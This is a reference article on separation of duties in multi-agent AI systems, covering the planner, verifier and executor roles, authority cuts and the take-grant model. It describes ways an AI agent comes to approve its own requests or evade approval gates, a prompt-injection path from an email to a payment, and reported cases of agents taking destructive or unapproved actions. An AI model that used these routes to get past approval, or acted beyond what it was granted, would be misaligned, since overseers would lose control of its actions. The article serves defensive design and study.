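# Separation of duties in multi-agent AI systems: planner, verifier and executor roles

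## Separation of duties and the roles of planner, verifier and executor

Separation of duties is the rule that no party may complete a sensitive operation alone. Accountants and banks use it to prevent fraud and catch mistakes, armed forces use a version of it to guard nuclear weapons, and computer scientists wrote it into their design principles in the 1970s. It now also applies to systems of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In these systems, a planner proposes an action, a verifier approves or refuses it, and an executor carries it out. This separation is most needed where an agent can request more permissions than it started with, because if the same agent can also approve the request, nothing outside it limits what it may do.

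### Two people for one payment

Banks call separation of duties "maker-checker". One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and a second, the checker, compares it with the paperwork and releases it. Simon and Zurko (1997) explain the purpose in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, using the example of purchase orders. An employee who both creates and approves orders can write a phony one and pocket the money. If two people must do these jobs, the same fraud requires a conspiracy, which is much more likely to be discovered.

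Separating duties also makes honest mistakes rarer. Suppose the maker gets one payment in a hundred wrong and the checker misses one error in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, one payment in ten thousand goes out wrong. But the second check adds very little if both rely on the same forged invoice.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, sets out the rule for US federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The standards agency NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls. GAO tells managers to consider separating authority over an operation, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. Nick Leeson, whose losses bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, had run both the bank's trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades. GAO also warns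 that two or more employees acting together can defeat the separation.

The two-person rule applies the same idea to weapons. In a launch centre for US Minuteman missiles, two officers compare the launch order with a code they keep in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two launch keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre must turn its keys as well.

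Separation of duties depends on assumptions about the people involved. They must be different people, since one officer with both keys can act alone. Neither may command the other, because a checker who takes orders from the maker will release whatever the maker enters. Each must also be able to recognise a wrong action, which US Air Force policy requires of both members of a pair. The rule does not constrain anyone with authority over both people. Missile officers check that an order is authentic, but their two keys do not restrain the president who gave it.

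A payment device from the 1980s shows how carefully the assumptions behind separation of duties need to be checked. Nash and Poland described the hand-held RGL250 in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* in 1990, when several thousand units were in use. A clerk types in a payment instruction without logging in. Two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, then check the details on the screen and approve them under their own passwords. The device computes the eight-digit code that shows the recipient the instruction is genuine only after both officers have approved it. The clerk can stay anonymous because the officers answer for the clerk's accuracy. To make collusion harder, management activates only one or two officers from each team each day. But the device also lets a manager serve as an authorising officer, and managers change passwords. A Green officer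 who could reset a Yellow officer's password unaided could give both approvals.

### How the rule entered computing

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, is the two-key rule, whose relevance to computers they credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973. A lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Since programs can hold the keys, the principle has never required both parties to be human.

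Separation of privilege depends on another of the eight principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they were wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Requiring two keys does not protect data that a maintenance script can reach without them. A third principle, least privilege, gives each program only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage when a check fails.

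They also described a problem that recurs whenever a program can request permissions. Suppose someone wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X. Checking O'Hara's current permissions is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the rule that governs the file, or change who may change that rule, and so on.

David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountant's version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987, in a paper comparing commercial and military security policies. Military policy was chiefly about secrecy, but they argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that records stay correct and match the world. A computer cannot directly check whether the goods on an invoice arrived. As Nash and Poland summarise it, Clark and Wilson's solution was to divide each operation into parts and have a different person perform each, so that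 a false record would need several people to vouch for it.

In the Clark-Wilson model, users can access protected data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Whoever certifies a program as sound may not run it. Simon and Zurko found that the model did not record who the certifier was, so a security administrator had to remember this restriction and enforce it by hand. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that people who wanted to collude could not count on being assigned together.

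### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no one may hold two conflicting roles. Nash and Poland illustrate this with a purchasing department, where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them against deliveries and agreed prices, and supervisors authorise payment. Static separation limits each group to its own step. The software needs only a list of who belongs to which group, and the rule is easy to audit.

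In real offices, people take on more than one role. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. Dynamic separation follows the same rule, letting people hold both roles but not use both on the same item. Nash and Poland's version lets a user perform a step on an item if the user has authority for that type of step and has performed no other step on that item.

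In one scheme for enforcing dynamic separation, each invoice carries a label with a slot for every type of step. A slot starts as "not yet executed" or "not permitted", and when someone completes the step, their user ID replaces the marker. Before each new step, the software looks for the user's ID in the other slots and refuses the step if it finds it. Unlike static separation, dynamic separation therefore depends on a trustworthy history of who did what.

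"Dynamic separation" can also mean a weaker rule, which Simon and Zurko call simple dynamic separation, that only stops a user from acting in both roles at the same time. An employee could still create an order in the morning, switch roles and approve it after lunch. The rule against acting in both roles on the same item, which they call object-based separation, prevents this. Below, "dynamic separation" means this stricter rule.

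Strict separation of duties can stall work when few people are available. Nash and Poland describe lunch breaks when the only authorised person in the office has already handled the invoice. They warn that if the system refuses to let that person continue, staff will borrow each other's passwords. They propose letting a second qualified user redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, as when one person crosses out a signature and another signs in its place.

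Both forms also depend on what the system counts as a party. One person may have several accounts, and Simon and Zurko insist that the separation must hold between users, not just between accounts. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, likewise defines a static policy by the minimum number of users needed to hold, between them, every permission a task requires. Mutually exclusive roles are the usual way to enforce such a policy.

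### Agents, credentials and the confused deputy

A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent program carries out the actions it requests. The model writes a request in a set format. The program passes it to a tool, such as a database client or a mail server, and adds the tool's reply to the text the model uses to choose its next action.

A tool needs a credential, which is a key, token or signature, to verify who made or approved a request. A principal is a person, agent or service with its own credential and its own enforceable permissions. The recorded set of those permissions is its grant. Two agents that share a credential are a single principal to any tool, even if their designers gave them different names. Privilege escalation means gaining or using a permission beyond those granted for the task.

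Agents also read a lot of text that their operators did not write, such as web pages, emails and error logs. The model receives this text in the same form as its instructions. Prompt injection is text in this material that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a sentence in a customer's email might tell the reader to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.

Programs with borrowed authority had the same weakness long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating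 system let it overwrite the billing file.

A confused deputy is a program that has been led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its operators, but no way to specify which to use. He pointed out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and a user without a token for the billing file could not direct any output there. An agent that holds a powerful credential and reads strangers' text is in the same position as the compiler, and each permission it gains increases what a stranger could lead it to do.

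### The payroll agent

For example, a maintenance agent in a company's IT department might keep nightly data jobs running, with read access to the payroll database and the error logs. One night the payroll job fails because a batch of employee records has tax codes in an outdated format. The agent can't fix the records without write access, so it requests that access to one table in the payroll database for thirty minutes. The request is reasonable, but the same access might also let the agent change a salary or the bank account it is paid into, either through a mistake in its repair script or because someone planted an instruction in an error log.

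When the duties are separated, the maintenance agent never receives the write access. It is the planner, the role that proposes actions but cannot carry them out. Its proposal names the records, the exact change and the access needed. The verifier, which may be a person in the payroll department or another agent with its own credential, approves or refuses the proposal. It cannot propose the action or carry it out. If it prefers a different repair, it must refuse and wait for a new proposal, because rewriting the change would mean approving its own work. The executor carries out approved actions but cannot approve any, and it is the only role that receives the temporary permission.

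The gate is ordinary deterministic code between the executor and the database that blocks any action without a valid approval. The verifier judges whether a change is a good idea, while the gate checks only that a valid approval covers the action, so it will pass a ruinous change if the verifier signed it. On the RGL250, the officers did the judging, and the sealed device withheld the code until both had approved. Without a gate, the executor can ignore the verifier's refusal. The gate gives little protection without complete mediation, which here means that every route to the payroll tables passes through it, including the administrator's console and the tool that restores backups.

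An auditor reviews actions after they have happened. GAO distinguishes detective controls like this, which discover an unwanted event so that someone can correct it, from preventive controls, which avoid the event. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first and notes that the value of detection depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem. An auditor who reads the log the next morning can restore a wrong tax code but may not recover a salary sent to a stranger's account. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo the records of tampering, which is a reason to keep the payroll log where the executor cannot alter it.

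| Party | Part in the payroll repair | Must not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes the change to the tax codes | Write to the database or approve the change |
| Verifier | Approves or refuses that exact change | Draft the change or carry it out |
| Gate | Blocks the change unless a valid approval covers it | Waive the approval |
| Executor | Makes the approved change | Approve anything |
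| Auditor | Reviews the log afterwards | Alter the log |

A company can assign these roles using static or dynamic separation. Static separation reserves the verifier's credential for a party that never plans. Dynamic separation lets an agent from a small pool plan one repair and verify another, provided the gate records which principal proposed each change and rejects that principal's approval of it.

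That check catches self-approval, in which a party approves its own request, when the party uses its own name. It misses chained self-approval, in which the requester approves through other agents that it instructs, configures, creates or impersonates. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a second agent, tells it that the repair is urgent and has it sign. The gate receives valid credentials from two principals, but the authority cut, the smallest number of independent signers whose joint approval satisfies the policy, is still one.

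## How an agent ends up approving its own request

Designers rarely intend to let an agent approve its own requests. The agent tends to gain that power through some other permission that made sense when somebody granted it. In the payroll example, the maintenance agent should be able to request write access to the tax codes but not approve the request. The table lists five ways it could end up able to do both.

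| Route | Powers that end up together | Check that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit its own permission settings | Using access and granting it | The administrator's decision |
| The agent acts under an engineer's credential | Proposing a change and approving it | A second person's approval |
| The agent creates, picks or instructs its approver | Making a request and steering the verdict | The verifier's independent judgement |
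| The agent hands the request to a more privileged agent | Choosing the action and commanding the access it needs | The limits on the original request |
| The executor accepts the words "this was approved" | Making a request and certifying its approval | The verifier's actual decision |

### Editing its own permissions

Suppose the company records the maintenance agent's permissions in a configuration file. The agent's work includes editing configuration files, because a wrong setting can make a nightly job fail. It can therefore add write access to payroll to its own entry without asking for approval. A gate that checks permissions in the same file will then allow the write.

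As with Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara, a review of current permissions would miss the problem, because the permissions file lists only read access to payroll until the agent edits it. An agent that can't edit the file may still be able to gain write access indirectly, by editing the script that rebuilds the file every night or by adding itself to a group whose members can write to payroll.

An agent's powers can also grow without any change to its code. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. They argue that adding a tool, changing a tool's definition or delegating to another agent should require a new approval or a new set of limits. That safeguard fails if the agent can add tools itself.

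### Acting under an engineer's credential

The quickest way to set up the maintenance agent is to run it under the account of the engineer who looks after the nightly jobs. That engineer can propose changes to payroll data and approve changes that colleagues propose, so the agent inherits both permissions. If it proposes the repair under its own name and approves it with the engineer's credential, the request passes the gate because the proposer and approver are listed as different principals. The log will show that the engineer approved the change, although the engineer may never have seen it.

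In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro change a live system without oversight, the Financial Times reported. This caused a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of an operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval but did not in this case, according to the text reposted in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

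Amazon rejected this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that any developer tool, or a manual change, could have caused the same problem. The company said the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

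The newspaper reported at least two outages linked to AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down By Its AI*. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

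Both sides agree that the access was too broad. Only the newspaper's account says that a second approval was missing, and AWS reportedly made one mandatory afterwards. If that account is right, Kiro never had to approve anything, because the credential it was using did not require approval. Kiro requests authorisation by default, and an engineer who reads the request carefully can stop a mistake by the tool. But that request would not have replaced a second person's approval, because the engineer who answers it is the person whose credential Kiro is using.

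### Choosing or instructing the approver

The company could give the verifier its own credential and still leave the maintenance agent in control of the verifier. The agent might write the verifier's instructions, for example telling it to approve any repair that runs without errors. It might choose which records the verifier sees. If there are several verifiers, it might send the proposal to one after another until one approves. In each case the signature is genuine, but the requester has influenced the decision. To count how many independent parties approved a request, the company has to trace who controls each signer.

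Developers of multi-agent software can easily build a system that lets an agent approve its own request without meaning to. Surapani and colleagues describe such systems as having an orchestrator, the main planning agent, which starts sub-agents that include verifiers. They recommend that an organisation record each agent's right to create sub-agents when it registers the agent.

An approver can also yield to pressure even when it has a separate identity and full access to the evidence. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated company workflows and ran them with ten language models. In one workflow, reviewers investigated an incident with an internal cause while a colleague blamed an outside vendor. The published finding wrongly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the same claim came from a vice-president with power over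 the reviewer. Reviewers facing the vice-president also opened fewer evidence records.

A follow-up experiment tested a colleague's job title separately from their power over the reviewer. Reviewers published a wrong cause in 50% of runs when a vice-president had power over them and in 25% when the vice-president did not. When the colleague was an engineer, the figures were 58% and 33%. The title alone therefore did not raise the error rate. The rate was 25 points higher when the colleague had power, but with only 12 runs in each group, that difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The simulated colleague was also making a claim rather than asking for permission. Even so, the result is a reason to keep a verifier out of the requester's chain of command.

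The choice of reviewer matters too. In another EAIR workflow, agents competed for a contract review by describing their abilities, and only one had access to the company policy that the review required. The workflow sent the contract to a different agent in 149 of 240 runs. Later steps usually contained the failure, which led to an approval in only six runs.

### Handing the request to a more privileged agent

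The payroll system might have a database agent with write access for its own routine work. The maintenance agent can't write to the tax codes, so it asks the database agent to update them. The database agent checks that it has permission and makes the change. Nobody approved the repair, but the database agent's own permission took the place of approval.

This is Hardy's confused deputy with an agent in the compiler's position. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define it formally. They begin with the set of everything that can supply information to an agent, including users, tools, databases and the agent itself. A list R of ordered pairs records permissions, so that (A, B) is in R if A may access B. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user who has logged in, and

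(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

For example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not allowed to read the human resources database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees data that the company had withheld. Checking the employee's identity does not prevent this, because the request really did come from the employee. The agent has to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

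The definition fits the payroll case if the maintenance agent takes the user's place and the company treats "write to the tax-code table" as a separate target. The separate target is needed because the agent is already allowed to read the payroll database, so that pair is on the list, and the list does not distinguish reading from writing.

A confused deputy can also start with prompt injection, when the instruction comes from someone with no standing at all. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a six-step path from an invoice summary to a payment:

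1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something beyond a summary, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
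6. The payment service can confirm who called it, but not that a stranger's email led the orchestrator to exceed the user's instructions.

This path is a hypothetical example. The user's limit disappears at the fourth step, and every later check passes because the finance agent is allowed to make payments.

### Limits that disappear without an attacker

Limits can also fail when no one intends harm. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. According to the paper, OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had never authorised.

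Xu and colleagues wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law to measure how often such things happen. In one, a user asks the agents to check pending vendor payments and draft a batch for authorisation, and adds that nothing may go out before the user approves, but the agents have tools that can issue the payments. A typical task has four required steps and three reserved actions, which require the user's explicit approval. Almost all the reserved actions are irreversible. The researchers planted no malicious text or hostile agent, so any overstepping comes from agents trying to finish the job.

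They gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of peers that pass work among themselves, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and only the workers at the bottom use the task tools. These are the averages over five language models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
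| Hierarchy, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The three-level hierarchy has the same number of workers as the network of eight peers, so that does not explain the difference. With the third level, completion is half a point higher and unauthorised action is eight points higher. However, deeper hierarchies also involve more handoffs and tool use, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

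Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to restatement. A supervisor rewrites the request for the next agent, and the user's limit is weakened or lost, usually at the first handoff. Their measurements support this explanation only in part. They had a language model read each run and judge whether the limit had reached the agent that acted. For Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level hierarchies, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. In nearly all of those cases, the worker apparently received the limit and acted anyway. Compared with human labels, the judge missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to explain the difference between the two rates.

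GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the multi-agent arrangements, the limit weakened or vanished in 44.7% of its runs, but its workers took reserved actions in only 0.6%. When the researchers kept Sol as the lead and used the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, agents took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks across the hierarchies, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and about 9% for Nano alone. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this risk, and companies have a financial reason to combine the models this way because the cheaper one does most of the work.

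The researchers also tested two ways of preserving the user's limits. In the more successful one, a separate agent reads only the original request and the list of tools, and writes a rule for each tool. Code then gives every call two scores. The first is 0 if the user's request already permits the tool, 1 if the tool needs further approval and 2 if it is off limits. The second is 0 if the call is within the permitted scope, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it is outside. The system acts on the higher score, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and refusing at 2. Drafting the vendor batch scores 0, while issuing a payment scores at least 1.

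This check reduced unauthorised actions in every combination of models and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The alternative passed the rules from agent to agent and let each agent narrow but never widen them. It stopped every reserved action, but agents narrowed the rules so far that the rules blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. In the main tests of both methods, the researchers automatically granted every request for confirmation, so a user who sometimes refused would have stopped more actions.

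Ma and colleagues studied the same weakness with confidential information. In their delegated-authorisation workflow, a relay agent passes a person's question to a specialist agent that can read restricted records, but the person is allowed to see only some of the fields in them. The specialist is a confused deputy in Siu and colleagues' sense, since it has access that the requester lacks.

Restricted information reached the requester in 70 of 90 runs. The rate ranged from one in nine runs for the most careful model to every run for four of the ten models. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. The relay forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so it added almost no protection. The models did treat some fields as sensitive. In the 30 human resources runs, performance ratings reached the requester 21 times, but no one's pay did.

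Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the requester's verified permissions were passed along with the question. In 20 new runs, the specialist disclosed nothing it should not have, and the requester still got an answer every time. They tested this change with only one model, so the result may not hold for all ten. Their framework is not about attacks but about agents whose actions are reasonable individually and break a company rule when combined. However, they do not rule out a manipulative requester as explicitly as Xu and colleagues rule out attackers.

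### Treating a report of approval as an approval

Suppose the maintenance agent asks a payroll officer about the tax-code repair. She replies that it looks sensible and that she will check the rates tomorrow. The agent writes "reviewed by payroll" on the ticket, another agent changes the ticket's status to "approved", and the executor makes the change. No one has approved the repair, even though no one lied. An attacker could get the same result by planting the word "approved" somewhere the executor reads.

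An EAIR workflow about sales discounts shows how a tentative opinion can turn into an approval. In one run, a finance manager said he was inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary left out that caveat, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount had been approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails were wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

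The error often began in the database entry, which misstated the decision in 43 of 150 runs, while the first summary of the deal did so in only 3 of 146. A status field with a few fixed values may be unable to record an opinion that falls short of a decision. Later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which wrong information appeared during a handoff. This was the only one of the five EAIR workflows in which the failure still occurred after repair, in 3 of 20 new runs.

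These emails misled a customer but did not trigger a payment, so the experiment does not measure how often an executor would act on a false report. The payroll executor would still have the same problem if it read approvals from the ticket. Telling it to carry out only approved changes would not help, because it would look for the approval in text the requester can write.

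## Counting the independent parties behind an approval

The number of names in an approval log can differ from the number of independent parties that approved the action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for counting those parties. It separates three powers that are easy to confuse in a multi-agent system: sending a message, approving an action and asking a tool to carry it out.

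### Messages, signatures and requests

Zhu and colleagues use the example of a $100 expense claim that the company has not approved. An agent that forwards the message "this expense is approved" may have no right to approve anything. An agent that can sign approvals may have no access to the payment tool, and the agent that can ask the tool to pay may be unable to sign. The model records each power separately:

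- The communication graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send messages to the second.
- The authorisation structure lists the qualified sets for each protected action x. A qualified set is a group of signers whose joint approval is enough. If any two of Ana, Ben and Chloe may approve a payment, the list L(x) contains three pairs.
- The execution graph shows who can request x from the tool, and whether the tool checks for an approval when the request arrives by that route. A route without the check is a gap in complete mediation.

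An approval reaches the tool as a proof, which is a bundle of signed statements. Each statement is tied to a particular claim, action, record and version of that record, and to a period during which it is valid. Let S(π) be the set of different principals whose genuine signatures appear in the proof π. The gate accepts π for action x when

Bind(π) = 1, Fresh(π) = 1, and Q ⊆ S(π) for some Q in L(x).

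Bind checks that the signatures cover this exact action and record, so an approval to correct a tax code can't be used to change a salary. Fresh checks that the approval has not expired. The last condition checks that the signers include a complete qualified set. The tool's own code runs these checks, so an agent can't get past the gate by writing that the signatures are genuine.

Repeated signatures from one principal count once. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies this rule in a scheme that records who authorised an agent's decision. The scheme requires signatures from k of n registered principals and rejects duplicates. This stops anyone from signing twice under one name, but it cannot detect when one party controls two of the registered principals.

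### The authority cut

The authority cut is the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in L(x).

An approval's cut, the smallest number of signers who can produce it, is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the policy requires both of two signers or any two of three. Adding eligible signers does not raise the cut. A rule that accepts any two of ten signers still has a cut of 2, and it gives an attacker 45 pairs to choose from.

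Zhu and colleagues interpret the cut as the number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. That interpretation depends on four assumptions:

1. Different parties control the credentials, and nobody can forge or share them.
2. Honest signers do not sign false claims that lack support.
3. A compromised signer can sign any properly formed false claim.
4. The gate cannot look up the truth for itself.

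The count of independent parties behind an approval is not valid if two signers share a key or an attacker can reuse an old proof. Stopping unapproved actions also requires complete mediation, which means checking every action for approval before it runs.

Agents can easily violate the first assumption, as when the maintenance agent starts a second agent to sign for it. The formula then gives 2 although the correct count is 1, because it assumes independence without testing it.

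### Tracing control with the effective cut

The effective cut adds that step. It is this reference's own extension, not a result from Zhu and colleagues. The closest published measure, from *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), counts separate paths of evidence instead of agents. If three of five reviewers must approve and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, that measure is 1, despite the five votes. The effective cut tracks who controls the reviewers rather than what they rely on.

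To find the effective cut, draw an arrow from u to v whenever u can make v approve, by instructing, configuring, creating or impersonating it. For any set of parties S, let R(S) be S together with everyone reachable from it by following arrows. The effective cut is the size of the smallest S for which R(S) contains a qualified set:

κ_eff(x) = min |S|, over all S such that Q ⊆ R(S) for some Q in L(x).

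S can include parties that have no right to sign. The effective cut is never larger than the authority cut, because the smallest qualified set is always a possible choice of S.

Suppose the payroll policy requires two signers, a verifier V and an operations agent O. The only qualified set is {V, O}, so the authority cut is 2. Now suppose the planner P writes V's instructions and created O. There is an arrow from P to each of them, so R({P}) = {P, V, O}. This set contains both required signers, so the effective cut is 1.

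The company could remove the second arrow by having the payroll department create and run O. Then R({P}) = {P, V}, which does not include O. No other single party reaches both signers either, so the effective cut is 2 again. But if V could give O instructions, P would reach O through V and the effective cut would fall back to 1.

The table adds F, a payroll officer whom no agent controls. The authority cut comes from the signing rule alone.

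| Signing rule | Signers P controls | Authority cut | Effective cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and O | None | 2 | 2 |
| V and O | V and O | 2 | 1 |
| V and O | V | 2 | 2 |
| Any two of V, O and F | V and O | 2 | 1 |
| V, O and F | V and O | 3 | 2 |

Adding an independent officer raises the effective cut only if the policy requires her signature. Otherwise, the other two signers can approve without her. Even with her signature required, the two parties needed are P and F, so F is the only check on the planner, as O is in the third row.

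Most companies have an administrator who can reset every signer's credential. That administrator has an arrow to each signer, so the effective cut is 1 whatever the signing rule. The RGL250's two approvals would likewise have an effective cut of 1 if one officer could reset the other's password. A company whose administrator can reset every credential can still check whether R({P}) contains a qualified set. If it does, the planner P can approve its own requests, directly or through other agents; otherwise it cannot, although the administrator remains a risk.

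The hard part is deciding where the arrows go. An agent that can edit the file of accepted signing keys can register its own key under V's name, so it has an arrow to every signer in the file. Sending V an ordinary proposal should not count as an arrow, or no verifier could be independent of a planner. But if the planner can reliably make V sign by putting a prompt injection in a proposal, it controls V as surely as if it wrote V's instructions. The company would have to test V to find out whether the planner can do this.

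An arrow also doesn't show how strong the control is. The vice-president in the EAIR experiments swayed only some reviewers. Leaving out a real arrow can make an approval look more independent than it is, so drawing the doubtful ones is safer. A single arrow can't represent joint control either, as when two administrators must agree before either can change V's instructions. In that case, V should join R(S) only once both administrators are in it.

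### Mutually exclusive roles

The static policy that Li and colleagues define also sets a minimum count, but it counts users. If the minimum is k, no group of k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions needed to complete the task.

One example is a purchase with four steps: ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The company wants the whole task to require at least three people, and no one to be able to both place orders and authorise payments. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can check deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Neither can both place orders and authorise payments, but together they can complete all four steps, which breaks the three-person rule.

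Making roles mutually exclusive can guarantee that a task involves several people. If no one may hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, the task requires at least three people, because each role supplies a necessary permission that the others lack. If finance staff are also barred from engineering and quality control, the two departments that place orders, no one can both order and pay.

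Li and colleagues warn that the policy can fail even when nobody breaks an exclusion. If an administrator later gives one role all four permissions, one person can complete the purchase. With agents, the same problem can arise without any change to the roles. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but permission to edit V's instructions can amount to permission to approve. A company could therefore perfectly enforce mutual exclusion between planner and verifier and still have an effective cut of 1.

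Changes in permissions over time can also undermine separation of duties. In another example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorise payment for his own order. Similarly, a planner might write V's instructions on Monday and lose its editing rights on Tuesday. V would still be following the planner's instructions on Wednesday, so the arrow should stay until someone independent replaces those instructions.

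Li and colleagues proved that checking whether any k − 1 users together hold all the permissions is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Checking that nobody has broken an exclusion is quick, but checking that a set of exclusions enforces the policy is also coNP-complete. This is true even when each exclusion covers only two roles and the policy only prevents a single user from holding every permission.

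The proof for the first problem uses set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list. Finding the effective cut has the same difficulty when a policy requires many signers and each party controls some of them. Small cases are much easier. To check whether the effective cut is 1, the company can follow the arrows from each party in turn and see whether they reach a qualified set.

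### Permissions that spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that no algorithm can answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara's future access for every possible set of rules for changing permissions. In response, computer scientists developed the take-grant model, which makes the question easy to answer by allowing only a few kinds of change.

Snyder (1980) describes the model in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. It represents a system as a graph of subjects, such as users, which can act, and objects, such as files, which cannot. Labelled arrows show who has which rights over what. A subject can change the graph in four ways:

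- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can add a new subject or object and choose its own rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights it has over something.

With these rules, an algorithm can determine in time proportional to the size of the graph whether x could ever obtain a particular right. A new agent is a poor approver for the agent that made it, because the create rule lets the maker keep the take right over it. If the planner creates O and an administrator later gives O permission to approve payroll changes, the planner can take that permission too.

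A right can also spread without its owner's help. Bishop gives an office example in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. Alice is allowed to read confidential documents in a vault, and she must lock her vault key in her desk when she leaves the office. Bobby, the head of building security, is not allowed to read the documents, but he has a master key to the desks. He can open Alice's desk, copy her key and enter the vault. In the model, Bobby's master key is a take right over Alice. A list of people cleared to read the documents would not include him.

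Snyder also worked out how many subjects must act for a right to reach someone new, a number he called the conspiracy. He gave each subject an access set, the part of the graph it can draw rights from or pass rights to without help. He built a second graph that linked two subjects if rights could pass between them, usually through something in both access sets. The smallest possible conspiracy is the number of subjects on the shortest path in this second graph from a subject that can obtain the right from its holder to one that can deliver it to the recipient.

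Suppose O has permission to approve payments and can put permissions into a shared store, while P can take permissions out of it. For P to get O's permission, O must deposit it and P must collect it, so the conspiracy has two members. If P had the take right over O itself, P could take the permission without O's help, and the conspiracy would have one member.

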